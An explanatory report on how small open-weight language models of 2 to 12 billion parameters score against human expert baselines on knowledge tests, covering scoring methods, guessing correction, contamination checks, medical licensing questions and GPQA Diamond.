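# Why Small Open-Weight Language Models Trail Human Experts on Knowledge Tests, and What the Gap Measures

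## How knowledge tests compare small models with people

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers test these models on questions like those people face in exams and at work, including multiple-choice papers in medicine or physics, trivia, and practical engineering problems. They often compare the result with an expert baseline, a score for human specialists that test makers sometimes measure and sometimes only estimate. For small models, with roughly 2 to 12 billion total parameters, the gap to the experts ranges from none to very large, depending on the test.

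### Parameters, training and open weights

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store everything the model has learned. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* describes a small model with 2,516,756,480 parameters. A computer normally stores each parameter in 16 bits, so the number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs. Google says the 12-billion-parameter version of its Gemma 4 needs 26.7 GB. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantization, reduces that to 6.7 GB but may lower the model's quality.

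Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so one parameter count is not always enough to describe a model's size. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step picks a few blocks of the network to process each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Google DeepMind reports that it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but the machine must still hold all 25.2 billion parameters in memory, and by that total it is not a small model. The "E4B" in Gemma 4 E4B refers to its 4.5 billion "effective" parameters. Its total is 8 billion because it also carries large tables that it uses only for quick lookups.

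Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The model learns most of its facts at this stage, since completing the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is" requires knowing the fact. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers train it on example answers, then reward the better of its own attempts. This can change test scores considerably. OpenBMB credits the last steps of its post-training with an average gain of 10.96 points on a set of reasoning and general benchmarks.

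Many small models are made by shrinking larger ones. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral shrank a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion parameters. At each size, Mistral removed the layers and dimensions that seemed to matter least (pruning), then trained the smaller model to match the original's next-token probabilities (distillation). This took 1 to 3 trillion training tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen 3 models.

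An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, but its training data may stay secret. For the small models in *Introducing Olmicro*, the research institute Ai2 also publishes the data, the code and 1,707 snapshots taken during training. Outsiders can then search the data for questions from knowledge tests. When test questions appear in the training data, which is called contamination, the test can end up measuring how well the model remembers that exam instead of what it knows about the subject.

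People choose models of this size mostly because they run on machines people already own. The two smallest Gemma 4 models work offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, while the 12B version suits consumer graphics cards. The blog essay *Small Is Beautiful* (2026) adds that businesses can keep confidential data on site, predict their costs, and use a service that no supplier can switch off. The essay quotes a Stanford study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues in which local models successfully answered 88.7% of a million real chat and reasoning queries. But that study counted models with up to 20 billion active parameters as local, so the figure is probably too high for the 2-to-12-billion class. Small models are also cheap to adapt. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes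 retraining the 3-billion-parameter Ministral, which loads in under 3 GB at 4-bit precision, to label protein functions.

Four families stand for the class in late 2026.

| Family | Developer | Versions in the class | Written reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 4B, 9B | On by default, can be switched off |
| Gemma 4 | Google DeepMind | E2B (5.1B in total), E4B (8B in total), 12B | Switchable |
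| Ministral 3 | Mistral | 3B, 8B | Separate reasoning version |
| MiniCPM5 | OpenBMB | 2B (2.5B in total) | Switchable |

An overall ranking of these models is a poor guide to their knowledge. MiniCPM5-2B, released in September 2026, averaged 53.9 across OpenBMB's 34 tests, while the larger Qwen3.5-4B averaged 51.1. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* pointed out that the smaller model still lost 14 of the 34. Those 14 include all five tests that OpenBMB classes as general knowledge. Its higher average came from areas such as coding, mathematics and tool use.

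### How a test is built and scored

A domain knowledge test is a set of questions from one field, each with an agreed answer, and the basic score is the percentage answered correctly. Four choices in how the test is set up can change that score even if the model stays the same.

Scores depend partly on whether the test is closed-book, with no search, documents or other tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 26B A4B scored 8.7% without tools and 17.2% with search, using the same parameters. Anyone comparing a model with experts therefore also needs to report what the experts could look up.

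The answer format matters at least as much. Multiple-choice questions test recognition, or picking the right answer from a list, while free-answer questions test recall, or producing the answer unaided. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on the same facts. In its example, a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Across the models tested, such reversed questions were harder than direct ones in free-answer form, but not in multiple-choice form. Free answers are also harder to mark, because "Oasis" and "the Gallagher brothers' band" may both deserve credit. Researchers now usually use another language model to mark them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) checked its model's marking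 against labels verified by hand and found 93% agreement.

Scores can also depend heavily on how testers count repeated attempts. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often sample several answers to each question. Counting a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right would make a four-choice test useless, because a blind guesser would pass 1 − (3/4)^16, or 99%, of the questions. Averaging over 16 attempts makes the score steadier without inflating it. Liu and colleagues label their reasoning results "pass@16", which usually means that one correct attempt is enough, but they probably averaged, since they give reducing variance as the purpose and their scores on a four-choice science exam fall far below 99%. An average is also fairer to compare with an expert's score, because a human candidate normally answers each question once.

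The last choice is whether to use thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Qwen3.5 models have thinking on by default. Comparisons that mix the two modes are easy to misread. In Google DeepMind's results, Gemma 4 E4B scores 69.4% with thinking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam over many subjects, while the older and much larger Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6% without it. It is unclear how much of the lead comes from better training and how much from thinking.

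Two laboratories rarely get the same score for the same model on the same test. Google DeepMind reports 60.0% for Gemma 4 E2B on MMLU-Pro, while OpenBMB reports 56.0%. For Qwen3.5-4B on the same test, the developer reports 79.1% and OpenBMB 78.0%. A lead of two or three points over an expert baseline is therefore weak evidence that the model outperforms experts when the score comes from another group's table. Even a well-run test can fail to measure the ability its name suggests, which is a problem of construct validity.

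### The guessing floor

Multiple-choice scores do not start at zero. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly on all the others. With *k* choices per question, a blind guess is right one time in *k*, so the expected accuracy *a* is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

and solving for *p* gives the corrected score:

$$p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

For an accuracy of 40% on four-choice questions, the formula gives (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. Out of 100 questions, the candidate knew 20, guessed at the other 80 and got 20 of those right by luck. An accuracy of 25% corresponds to no knowledge. Ai2 notes that the largest model in Pythia, a suite of research models from 2023, scores around chance on MMLU, a four-choice exam across school and professional subjects. That model has 12 billion parameters, which puts it at the top of the small class. Ai2's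 own 275-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, so size alone does not determine the score.

The correction is rough because it is accurate only for candidates who either know an answer or guess blindly, and few do. Someone who never knows the answer outright but can always rule out two of the four choices will score 50%, which the formula treats as knowing a third of the material. The formula can also underestimate what a candidate knows. Test writers design wrong choices to be tempting, and a candidate who knows 40 answers in 100 and falls for a tempting wrong choice on the other 60 scores 40%, which the formula cuts to 20%. Some models also tend to pick a particular position in the list, whatever it contains. To deal with this, Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times, shuffling the choices so that each position held the right answer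 twice.

Correcting for guessing leaves the order of two candidates on the same test unchanged, but with four choices it widens the gap between them by a third. Liu and colleagues found that MMLU scores in the Ministral family fell from 81.0% for the 24-billion-parameter parent to 70.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model, a drop of 10.3 points as reported and 13.7 after correction. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, scores fell from 79.3% to 59.2%, or 20.1 points. On these figures, guessing explains part of the difference between the two drops, but not all of it. The rest may reflect how much easier recognition is than recall, or simply that the two tests cover different things.

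### What a wrong answer can reflect

A model may get a question wrong because it never stored the fact, because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, or because it had every fact it needed but made a reasoning error, such as an algebra mistake after recalling the right formula. The percentage score is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More training data or more parameters can help with a missing fact, while a different prompt may be enough to retrieve a stored one.

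Calderon and colleagues tested whether models lack facts or store them but fail to recall them. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave the model each original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the key name. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied the name in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by completing the passage or by answering a question placed at the end of it. They counted a fact as known if, without the passage, the model gave a majority of right answers on each of four questions, two of them reversed. The strongest models they tested encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

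Part of that gap comes from the definitions. One success is enough to count a fact as encoded, and one failure is enough to count it as not known, so a less strict rule would find fewer retrieval failures. The 13 models in the study included Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Calderon and colleagues found that scaling mainly increased how much a model encoded, without necessarily improving its recall. Facts the model never encoded should therefore account for a larger share of a small model's errors than of a large one's.

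Sok and colleagues used a simpler method to look for facts that models store but fail to retrieve. They asked 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, closed-book questions and then supplied the first token of the correct answer. On answers at least two tokens long, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors in English. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the English part of one benchmark rose from 35.6% to 57.7%. A random first token made every model less accurate, so merely starting the answer does not explain the gain.

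However, a hint can give away part of the answer. Someone told that a city starts with "Ven" can rule out most cities, and may reach Venice without having known the answer. Sok and colleagues accept that correcting an answer with a hint does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. Their better evidence is that the models also solved most of the corrected questions without a hint, when they sampled their own reasoning. Retrieval failures are therefore real and probably common, but a fifth to a half is best read as the share of errors that a hint can correct. The share for which the model had already stored the fact may be smaller.

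Reasoning can improve while stored knowledge shrinks. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral that lost 20 points on trivia scored 60.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.8% for its 24-billion-parameter parent. Liu and colleagues also varied the teacher that the small model learned from during pretraining. A post-trained teacher made the student much better at mathematics and code but barely changed its scores on MMLU and TriviaQA.

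## Small models and the expert score on medical exam questions

On questions from the US medical licensing exam, one small model of 2026 scores above the figure usually quoted for human experts. On short factual questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same model scores 16 points below the expert figure. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) reports both results, having tested fourteen language models on 3,076 medical questions. The models answered with the choices shown and then, on three of the four tests, with the choices withheld. To check for contamination, the study also showed the models only the choices and had them write the question.

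### Four small models on four tests

MedQA supplies 1,273 of the questions, all from the US licensing exam. A typical one describes a patient in about 117 words and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment. MedMCQA supplies another 1,000. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) compiled it from mock papers and from the entrance exams Indian doctors sit for postgraduate training. Its questions average 13 words and usually depend on a single fact. Nananukul and Kejriwal drew their sample from the questions taken from real exam papers.

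*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), with 500 questions, is closer to a reading test. It uses medical papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The test-taker reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. The remaining 303 questions come from MedBullets, a question bank of patient cases for exam preparation.

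Nananukul and Kejriwal tested one smaller and one larger model from each of six developers. They added two open-weight models of known size, but most of their analysis covers the original twelve. Only four of the fourteen have between 2 and 12 billion parameters. One of these, MedGemma 4B, is a version of Google's Gemma trained further on medical data. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when shown the answer choices.

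| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 69.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Best score by any of the fourteen | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 89.1 |
| Expert figure | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | none |
| Pass mark | 60.0 | 50.0 | none | none |

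All four small models score above both pass marks. Only Qwen3.5-9B beats the expert figure of 87% on MedQA, and its lead of 4.9 points is larger than the sampling error. MedGemma 4B scores just below the expert figure, but the difference is within sampling error because its 95% confidence interval runs from 83.5 to 87.4%. Qwen3.5-9B's lead on PubMedQA is also within sampling error, as its interval extends below the expert figure to 77.1%. On MedMCQA, the closest small model is 15.9 points below the expert figure.

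According to the study's summary, two of the six smaller models pass the expert score on MedQA, where "smaller" means smaller than the same developer's other model. One of the two is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. GPT-OSS 20B, with 21 billion parameters, is also too large for the small class of 2 to 12 billion. One of the four models in that class passes.

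The same grouping affects the study's estimate of how much model size raises scores. Over all 3,076 questions, the larger model of each pair leads by an average of 8.7 points, or 10.3 points without the DeepSeek and OpenAI pairs. Even then, size is not the only difference within a pair. Llama 3.1 8B is nine months older than the larger Llama it is paired with, and Alibaba does not disclose the size of Qwen 3.7 Plus. The cleanest comparison is probably between MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, which were released together. The 27B model leads by 6.6 points.

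Training can matter more than size. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, but Qwen3.5-9B came out 20 months later and scores 24.4 points higher on MedQA. No larger model in the study leads its smaller partner by that much on this test. Older small models did far worse. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022, extended in 2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 37.6% on MedQA, even with a majority vote over 100 attempts per question, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

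### Patient cases and single facts

In a long patient case, a model that has not stored the link between one symptom and a disease may still reach the diagnosis from the patient's age, blood tests or other symptoms, and it can rule out choices that do not fit. A 13-word question about which nerve supplies a muscle leaves little to reason from if the model has not stored the fact. Liévin and colleagues describe MedMCQA as more centred on knowledge and the licensing questions as more focused on problem solving. The two differ in degree, since *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, lists diagnosis, comparison and calculation among the skills that MedMCQA requires.

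Nananukul and Kejriwal include one MedMCQA question that the two Qwen models answered differently. Both models wrote fluent, confident explanations of about the same length, but the explanations differed on one anatomical fact. The smaller model got that fact wrong and based its wrong answer on it.

The scores of those two models fit this account. Qwen3.5-9B trails Qwen 3.7 Plus by only 2.8 points on MedQA but by 9.7 on MedMCQA, as one would expect of a model that reasons well but has stored less knowledge. The other three small models do not follow this pattern, and each trails its larger partner by a similar margin on both tests: Ministral 8B by 11.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA, MedGemma 4B by 6.4 and 6.7, and Llama 3.1 8B by 22.4 and 21.0. Qwen3.5-9B may differ because it ran in thinking mode, and reasoning should help more with MedQA's detailed cases than with MedMCQA's single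 facts.

Small size explains only part of the change in the gap to experts. Qwen3.5-9B scores 4.9 points above the expert figure on MedQA and 15.9 below it on MedMCQA, a swing of 20.8 points. On MedMCQA, the best score by any model is 10.9 points lower and the expert figure is 3 points higher, which leaves about 7 points specific to the small model.

Model size makes little difference on PubMedQA, which supplies the evidence needed to answer each question. The larger models lead by 1.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B matches the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash at 77.8%. But long cases do not always favour small models. The larger models lead by 13.4 points on MedBullets, the widest margin of the four tests, even though it uses the same format as MedQA. Its cases imitate the later stages of the licensing exam, which may require rarer knowledge as well as reasoning.

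### Where the three expert figures come from

Nananukul and Kejriwal took the expert scores of 87, 90 and 78% from Liévin and colleagues, who had gathered them from three different sources. No experts took the tests for the study itself.

The 87% probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the exam collection MMLU. It reports that real US medical licensing candidates at the 95th percentile score around 87%. The figure therefore describes a very strong exam taker, who may never have practised as a specialist. It also refers to the real exam, not to the questions in MedQA. Liévin and colleagues use 87% for both MMLU's medical questions and MedQA, although they found MedQA harder for OpenAI's Codex, which scored about 13 points lower on it. If people also find MedQA harder, a 95th-percentile candidate would score below 87% on it,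 and Qwen3.5-9B's lead is larger than it looks.

The 90% expert score for MedMCQA has weaker support. Pal and colleagues state that "merit candidates" in the Indian exams average 90% marks, but they cite no source and did not test any candidates on their dataset. Marks may also differ from the share of questions answered correctly if an exam deducts marks for wrong answers.

The 78% human score on PubMedQA comes from one person. Jin and colleagues had two medical students label the questions. One could read each paper's conclusion, while the other answered from the rest of the abstract, as the models do. The 78% appears to be how often the second student's first answer matched the final label. The two students settled disagreements by discussion, so the student whose score became the human baseline also helped write the answer key. On 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 3.6 points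 either way.

None of the three figures measures how practising specialists scored on the questions the models answered. Some other medical tests do have measured human scores. On *MedXpertQA* (2025), a much harder set, the human score is 42.6%, calculated from the recorded answers of senior medical students and trainees, often 500 or more per question. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 18.9%. The "experts" on this test are not yet licensed. The general rules for choosing a human baseline are covered below with the chemistry and maintenance tests, where researchers tested people directly.

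Even the best large models score below the 90% expert figure for MedMCQA. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, both scored 83.8%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.9 points below the expert figure. Of that gap, 9.7 points are the measured difference between this model and the best models in the study. The other 6.2 points separate the best models from the expert figure, which has no source. They could reflect missing knowledge, an inflated expert figure or faulty questions.

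Faulty questions probably account for some of the gap. All twelve models missed the same 48 of the 1,000 MedMCQA questions, and some of these have garbled answer choices. If all 48 were faulty and left out, the two leading models would score 88.0%, just below the expert score. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107 questions that all twelve models missed across the four tests. It marked the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them, but no clinician has reviewed these results.

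The study also averages the three expert figures, weighted by the size of each test, to get a single expert score of 86.5%, and concludes that most smaller models remain well below expert level. This combined score is a poor summary for small models. Qwen3.5-9B scores below it despite beating the expert figure on two of the three tests, because it falls far short on the third, where the expert figure is least reliable. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the models' averages include MedBullets and the expert score does not.

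### The same questions without choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer choices from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, so the models had to supply the answers. They left out PubMedQA, where the choices are always yes, no and maybe. On the remaining 2,576 questions, mean accuracy across the twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

| | Choices shown | Choices withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.3 | 46.5 |
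| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 |
| Mean of the six smaller models | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Mean of the six larger models | 87.3 | 57.6 |

When the answer choices were removed, the larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points, and it grew in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. That is true in percentage points, but lucky guesses alone may explain it. Correcting for guessing turns a lead of 10.1 points into about 13.5, almost exactly the lead measured without choices. The correction also predicts the lead to within about a point in four of the six pairs, though the Qwen gap widened more than predicted and the Llama gap less.

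Nananukul and Kejriwal report in their supplement that the widening also disappears when models are compared by odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Based on the group averages in the table, the larger models' odds are about 2.0 times the smaller models' when choices are given and 1.7 times when they are not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small models depend on the choices more than large models do.

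Guessing explains much less of the overall fall. Correcting for it lowers the mean score with choices from 82.3% to about 76%, still 25 points above the score without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute the fall largely to skill at using the choices, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognising the right one, and both surely happen.

Some questions also stop making sense without their choices. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Without a list, many statements are true, but only one matches the answer key. The study kept such questions, so its figure for unaided recall is probably too low. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the free answers against the key. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called one borderline. Careless marking is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the review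 only checked whether answers matched the key, and a question may have good answers that the key does not list.

The amount the models wrote also changed. Qwen3.5-9B processed about 5,700 tokens per question with the choices shown and about 530 without them, counting both prompt and answer. Its thinking mode was on for multiple choice and apparently off for the free answers, so its 36.8-point drop reflects the loss of both the choices and the written reasoning. Thinking seems to have added about 3 points to its score on the multiple-choice tests. It may help more when a model must recall a fact, since thinking recovered many facts that models had otherwise failed to recall in experiments by Calderon and colleagues.

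MedGemma 4B lost 40.0 points without the answer choices and MedGemma 27B lost 37.6, the two largest falls in the study. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the choices. Consistent with this, MedGemma 4B beats Ministral 8B by 6 points with choices but trails it by 2 without them. But the two MedGemma models also used the fewest tokens per question in this setting, roughly 200 each, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. The study does not establish whether medical training or short answers caused the larger fall.

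Qwen3.5-9B's 55.2% on the open version of MedQA is not directly comparable to the expert figure of 87%, because no human took the version without answer choices. Doctors would presumably also lose points on it, but nobody has measured how many. The experiment therefore shows how much the choices help the models, but not how far the models trail experts on unaided recall.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

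All four tests are public and few developers publish their training data, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of contamination. In the reconstruction test, a model received the four answer choices and a hint about the type of exam, then tried to write the original question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the two questions asked for the same thing. The test assumes that if a model can recover a specific question from its choices, the question was probably in its training data.

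Qwen 3.7 Plus recovered the most questions, at 26.8%. Among the small models, MedGemma 4B recovered 15.5%, Qwen3.5-9B 13.8%, Ministral 8B 11.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%. Across the twelve models, the recovery rate correlated strongly with multiple-choice accuracy (0.87). This could be because memorised questions raised the scores, or because better models are better at working out a question from its choices.

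To separate these explanations, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. Models scored 7.4 points higher on the reconstructed questions with the choices shown, and 14.5 points higher without them. But reconstructed questions are a small minority, so excluding them barely changes the score. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scores 82.4% on the questions it could not reconstruct and 83.3% on all of them. Most of the score would therefore remain even if the model had memorised every question it reconstructed.

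Three further checks make memorisation look even less likely. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as something a model could infer from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. Models were also given the first half of 180 questions and asked to continue them. Telling a model which test the question came from did not bring its continuation closer to the real text. Finally, when Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstruction and a right answer disappeared. The link probably arose because easy questions are both easier to answer and easier to reconstruct from their choices.

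The test seems to measure mainly how guessable a question is, and it cannot rule out contamination. A model may have trained on a question and kept only the association between its topic and the right answer, so that it cannot reproduce the question, or it may have seen the question in other words. MedQA and MedMCQA also come with public training sets of about 10,200 and 182,800 questions. Training on these sets is legitimate and does not count as contamination, but it makes a model better at this type of exam without necessarily improving its grasp of medicine as much. The study did not trace how much of such material any of the models saw.

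### Free-form health questions

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, April 2026, revised in November) tested models on questions like those the public asks, rather than on exam questions. Fifty came from MedQuAD, which draws on US government health pages, and 50 from MedicationQA, which covers the use and side effects of drugs. Each model answered every question ten times, in at most six sentences. A 20-billion-parameter judge model compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1.

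| | MedQuAD | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (closed, for reference) | 0.73 | 0.76 |

These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and Buskila gives no human score, so they cannot be compared with the expert scores. They are useful mainly because Buskila, unlike Nananukul and Kejriwal, compares the medical model with a general model of the same size and family. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a later version of the medical model, did no better than Gemma 3 4B on either set. The earlier version's high exam scores may therefore reflect skills that matter less in open answers, although the two studies used different versions and questions.

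Buskila concludes that size improves the answers and medical training does not. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker than his conclusion suggests. He dismisses the differences between MedGemma and Gemma 3 4B because their confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B also overlap. With only 50 questions per set, the study could easily miss a moderate effect of size or medical training.

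Individual answers are sometimes more informative than the averages. Asked for the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a rare bone disease, MedGemma 1.5 4B named the gene GNAS. The reference answer gives EXT1 and EXT2, and the model's mean score over its ten attempts was zero. The judge's scores can also be misleading. Asked whether the sedative alprazolam can lower blood pressure, Gemma 3 4B said yes and averaged 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano replied that doctors do not typically use the drug to treat high blood pressure, and averaged 0.04. This more cautious reply scored so low because the reference answer rested on one narrow finding about emergency patients.

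## GPQA Diamond, where small models reach the expert score

GPQA, a science test that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, allows a fairer comparison than the medical exams because two groups of experts have taken it. On GPQA Diamond, its hardest part, three small models from 2026 score between 76% and 82% according to their developers, while the PhD holders OpenAI recruited scored about 70%. However, other expert scores for GPQA range from 65% to about 81%, and no small model clearly beats 81%.

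### How experts wrote and checked the questions

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-choice questions in their own fields. Two other experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the same field then tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert's attempt. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with free use of web search, and spent over half an hour per question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-experts got 34% right, nine points above random guessing.

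GPQA's standard set has 448 questions, and Diamond consists of the 198 hardest. A question qualified for Diamond if most of the non-experts missed it and both experts got it right. It also qualified if only one expert got it right, provided the other made a clear mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* leaves out this exception, but without it the experts would have scored 100% on Diamond by definition.

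The checks did not catch every error. One question in quantum computing had a badly worded premise and a wrong coefficient in the choice marked correct, but a physicist could tell which choice the writer meant. Such errors probably affect few scores on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so at most a few answers can be wrong in ways that a strong model cannot predict.

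### Which expert score to use

The validating experts averaged 65% on all the questions the team collected, including those it later dropped. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, so even a perfect expert would have fallen short of 100%. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the key, the expert had made a recognisable mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises 65% to about 74%, which is a rough lower limit for the share of sound questions.

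Rein and colleagues also report that the same experts scored about 81% on Diamond alone. The selection rule raises this figure, because a question could enter Diamond only if at least one of the two experts had answered it correctly. Experts whose answers didn't affect which questions were chosen would probably score lower.

OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and they did score lower, at just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. OpenAI has since given 70% as the expert baseline. This is the fairest of the three figures, because these experts answered the Diamond questions and played no part in selecting them. But OpenAI did not report in its announcement how many experts took part, how much time they had, or whether each answered only questions from their own field. A few tired or poorly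 matched experts could have lowered the average.

Some sources, including Artificial Analysis' page, also give 65% as the expert score for Diamond, although it belongs to the larger set. Using it makes a model look better than it should. The table compares the scores that developers reported for five small models with all three figures. "Level" means the expert figure lies inside the model's 95% confidence interval.

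| | Total parameters | Score (%) | 95% interval | Against 65% | Against 70% | Against 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 81.7 | 76.3–87.1 | Above | Above | Level |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 78.8 | 73.1–84.5 | Above | Above | Level |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 76.2 | 70.3–82.1 | Above | Above | Level |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 58.6 | 51.7–65.5 | Level | Below | Below |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 43.4 | 36.5–50.3 | Below | Below | Below |

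The intervals come from the standard error of a percentage, where *a* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{198}} \approx 0.028$$

At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 5.6 points either way. Qwen3.5-9B's 5.5-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B amounts to 11 questions.

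The expert score also has a sampling error, about 3.3 points at 70%. If the two errors are independent, Qwen3.5-9B leads the experts by 2.7 standard errors, Gemma 4 12B by 2.0 and Qwen3.5-4B by only 1.4. By this stricter test, the 9B model beats OpenAI's experts, the 12B model probably does, and the 4B model might only match them. The true uncertainty is likely somewhat smaller because the models and experts answered the same questions, though it would be larger if OpenAI recruited only a few people.

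### Parameter counts and independent checks

Two of the Gemma models are larger than their names suggest. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters, a count from which Google DeepMind excludes the lookup table for each layer. Gemma 4 E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters but 8 billion in total. It scores 17.6 points below Qwen3.5-4B, which is close to its effective size, and 23.1 points below Qwen3.5-9B, which is close to its total size.

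All five scores come from the models' developers. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the published scores. The largest difference was 2.8 points, about one standard error, so developers do not seem to inflate their GPQA scores as a rule, though none of the eight models was small.

Outside tests of the older Qwen3-8B show how much the settings can change a score. The developer reports 62.0% with thinking, but *D-COT* (2026), a study of ways to shorten a model's reasoning, measured 43.0%. In that study, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 31% of the model's responses. Giving each of those responses the 25% that a blind guess would earn raises the score to 50.8%. The rest of the gap may come from the prompt or from limits on reasoning length. For Qwen3.5, Qwen recommends allowing 32,768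 tokens for most questions and 81,920 for very hard ones. Someone who runs the model on a laptop with a much lower limit should expect a score below 81.7%.

### Why scores rose so fast at the same size

Models with about 4 billion parameters gained 20 points on GPQA in roughly ten months. The first three rows below come from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which labels the test "GPQA", though the test is almost certainly GPQA Diamond.

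| | Released | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Spring 2025 | 41.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, updated version | August 2025 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, which also reads images | Autumn 2025 | 55.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Early 2026 | not given | 76.2 |

One reason small models reach the expert score is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training small models this way in two phases, using two larger models with 32 and 235 billion parameters. The small model first learned to imitate answers the larger models had written, some with thinking and some without. Then it wrote its own answers, and at each token the training moved its probabilities closer to those of the larger model. This second phase corrects the mistakes the small model actually makes, instead of only showing it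 good answers.

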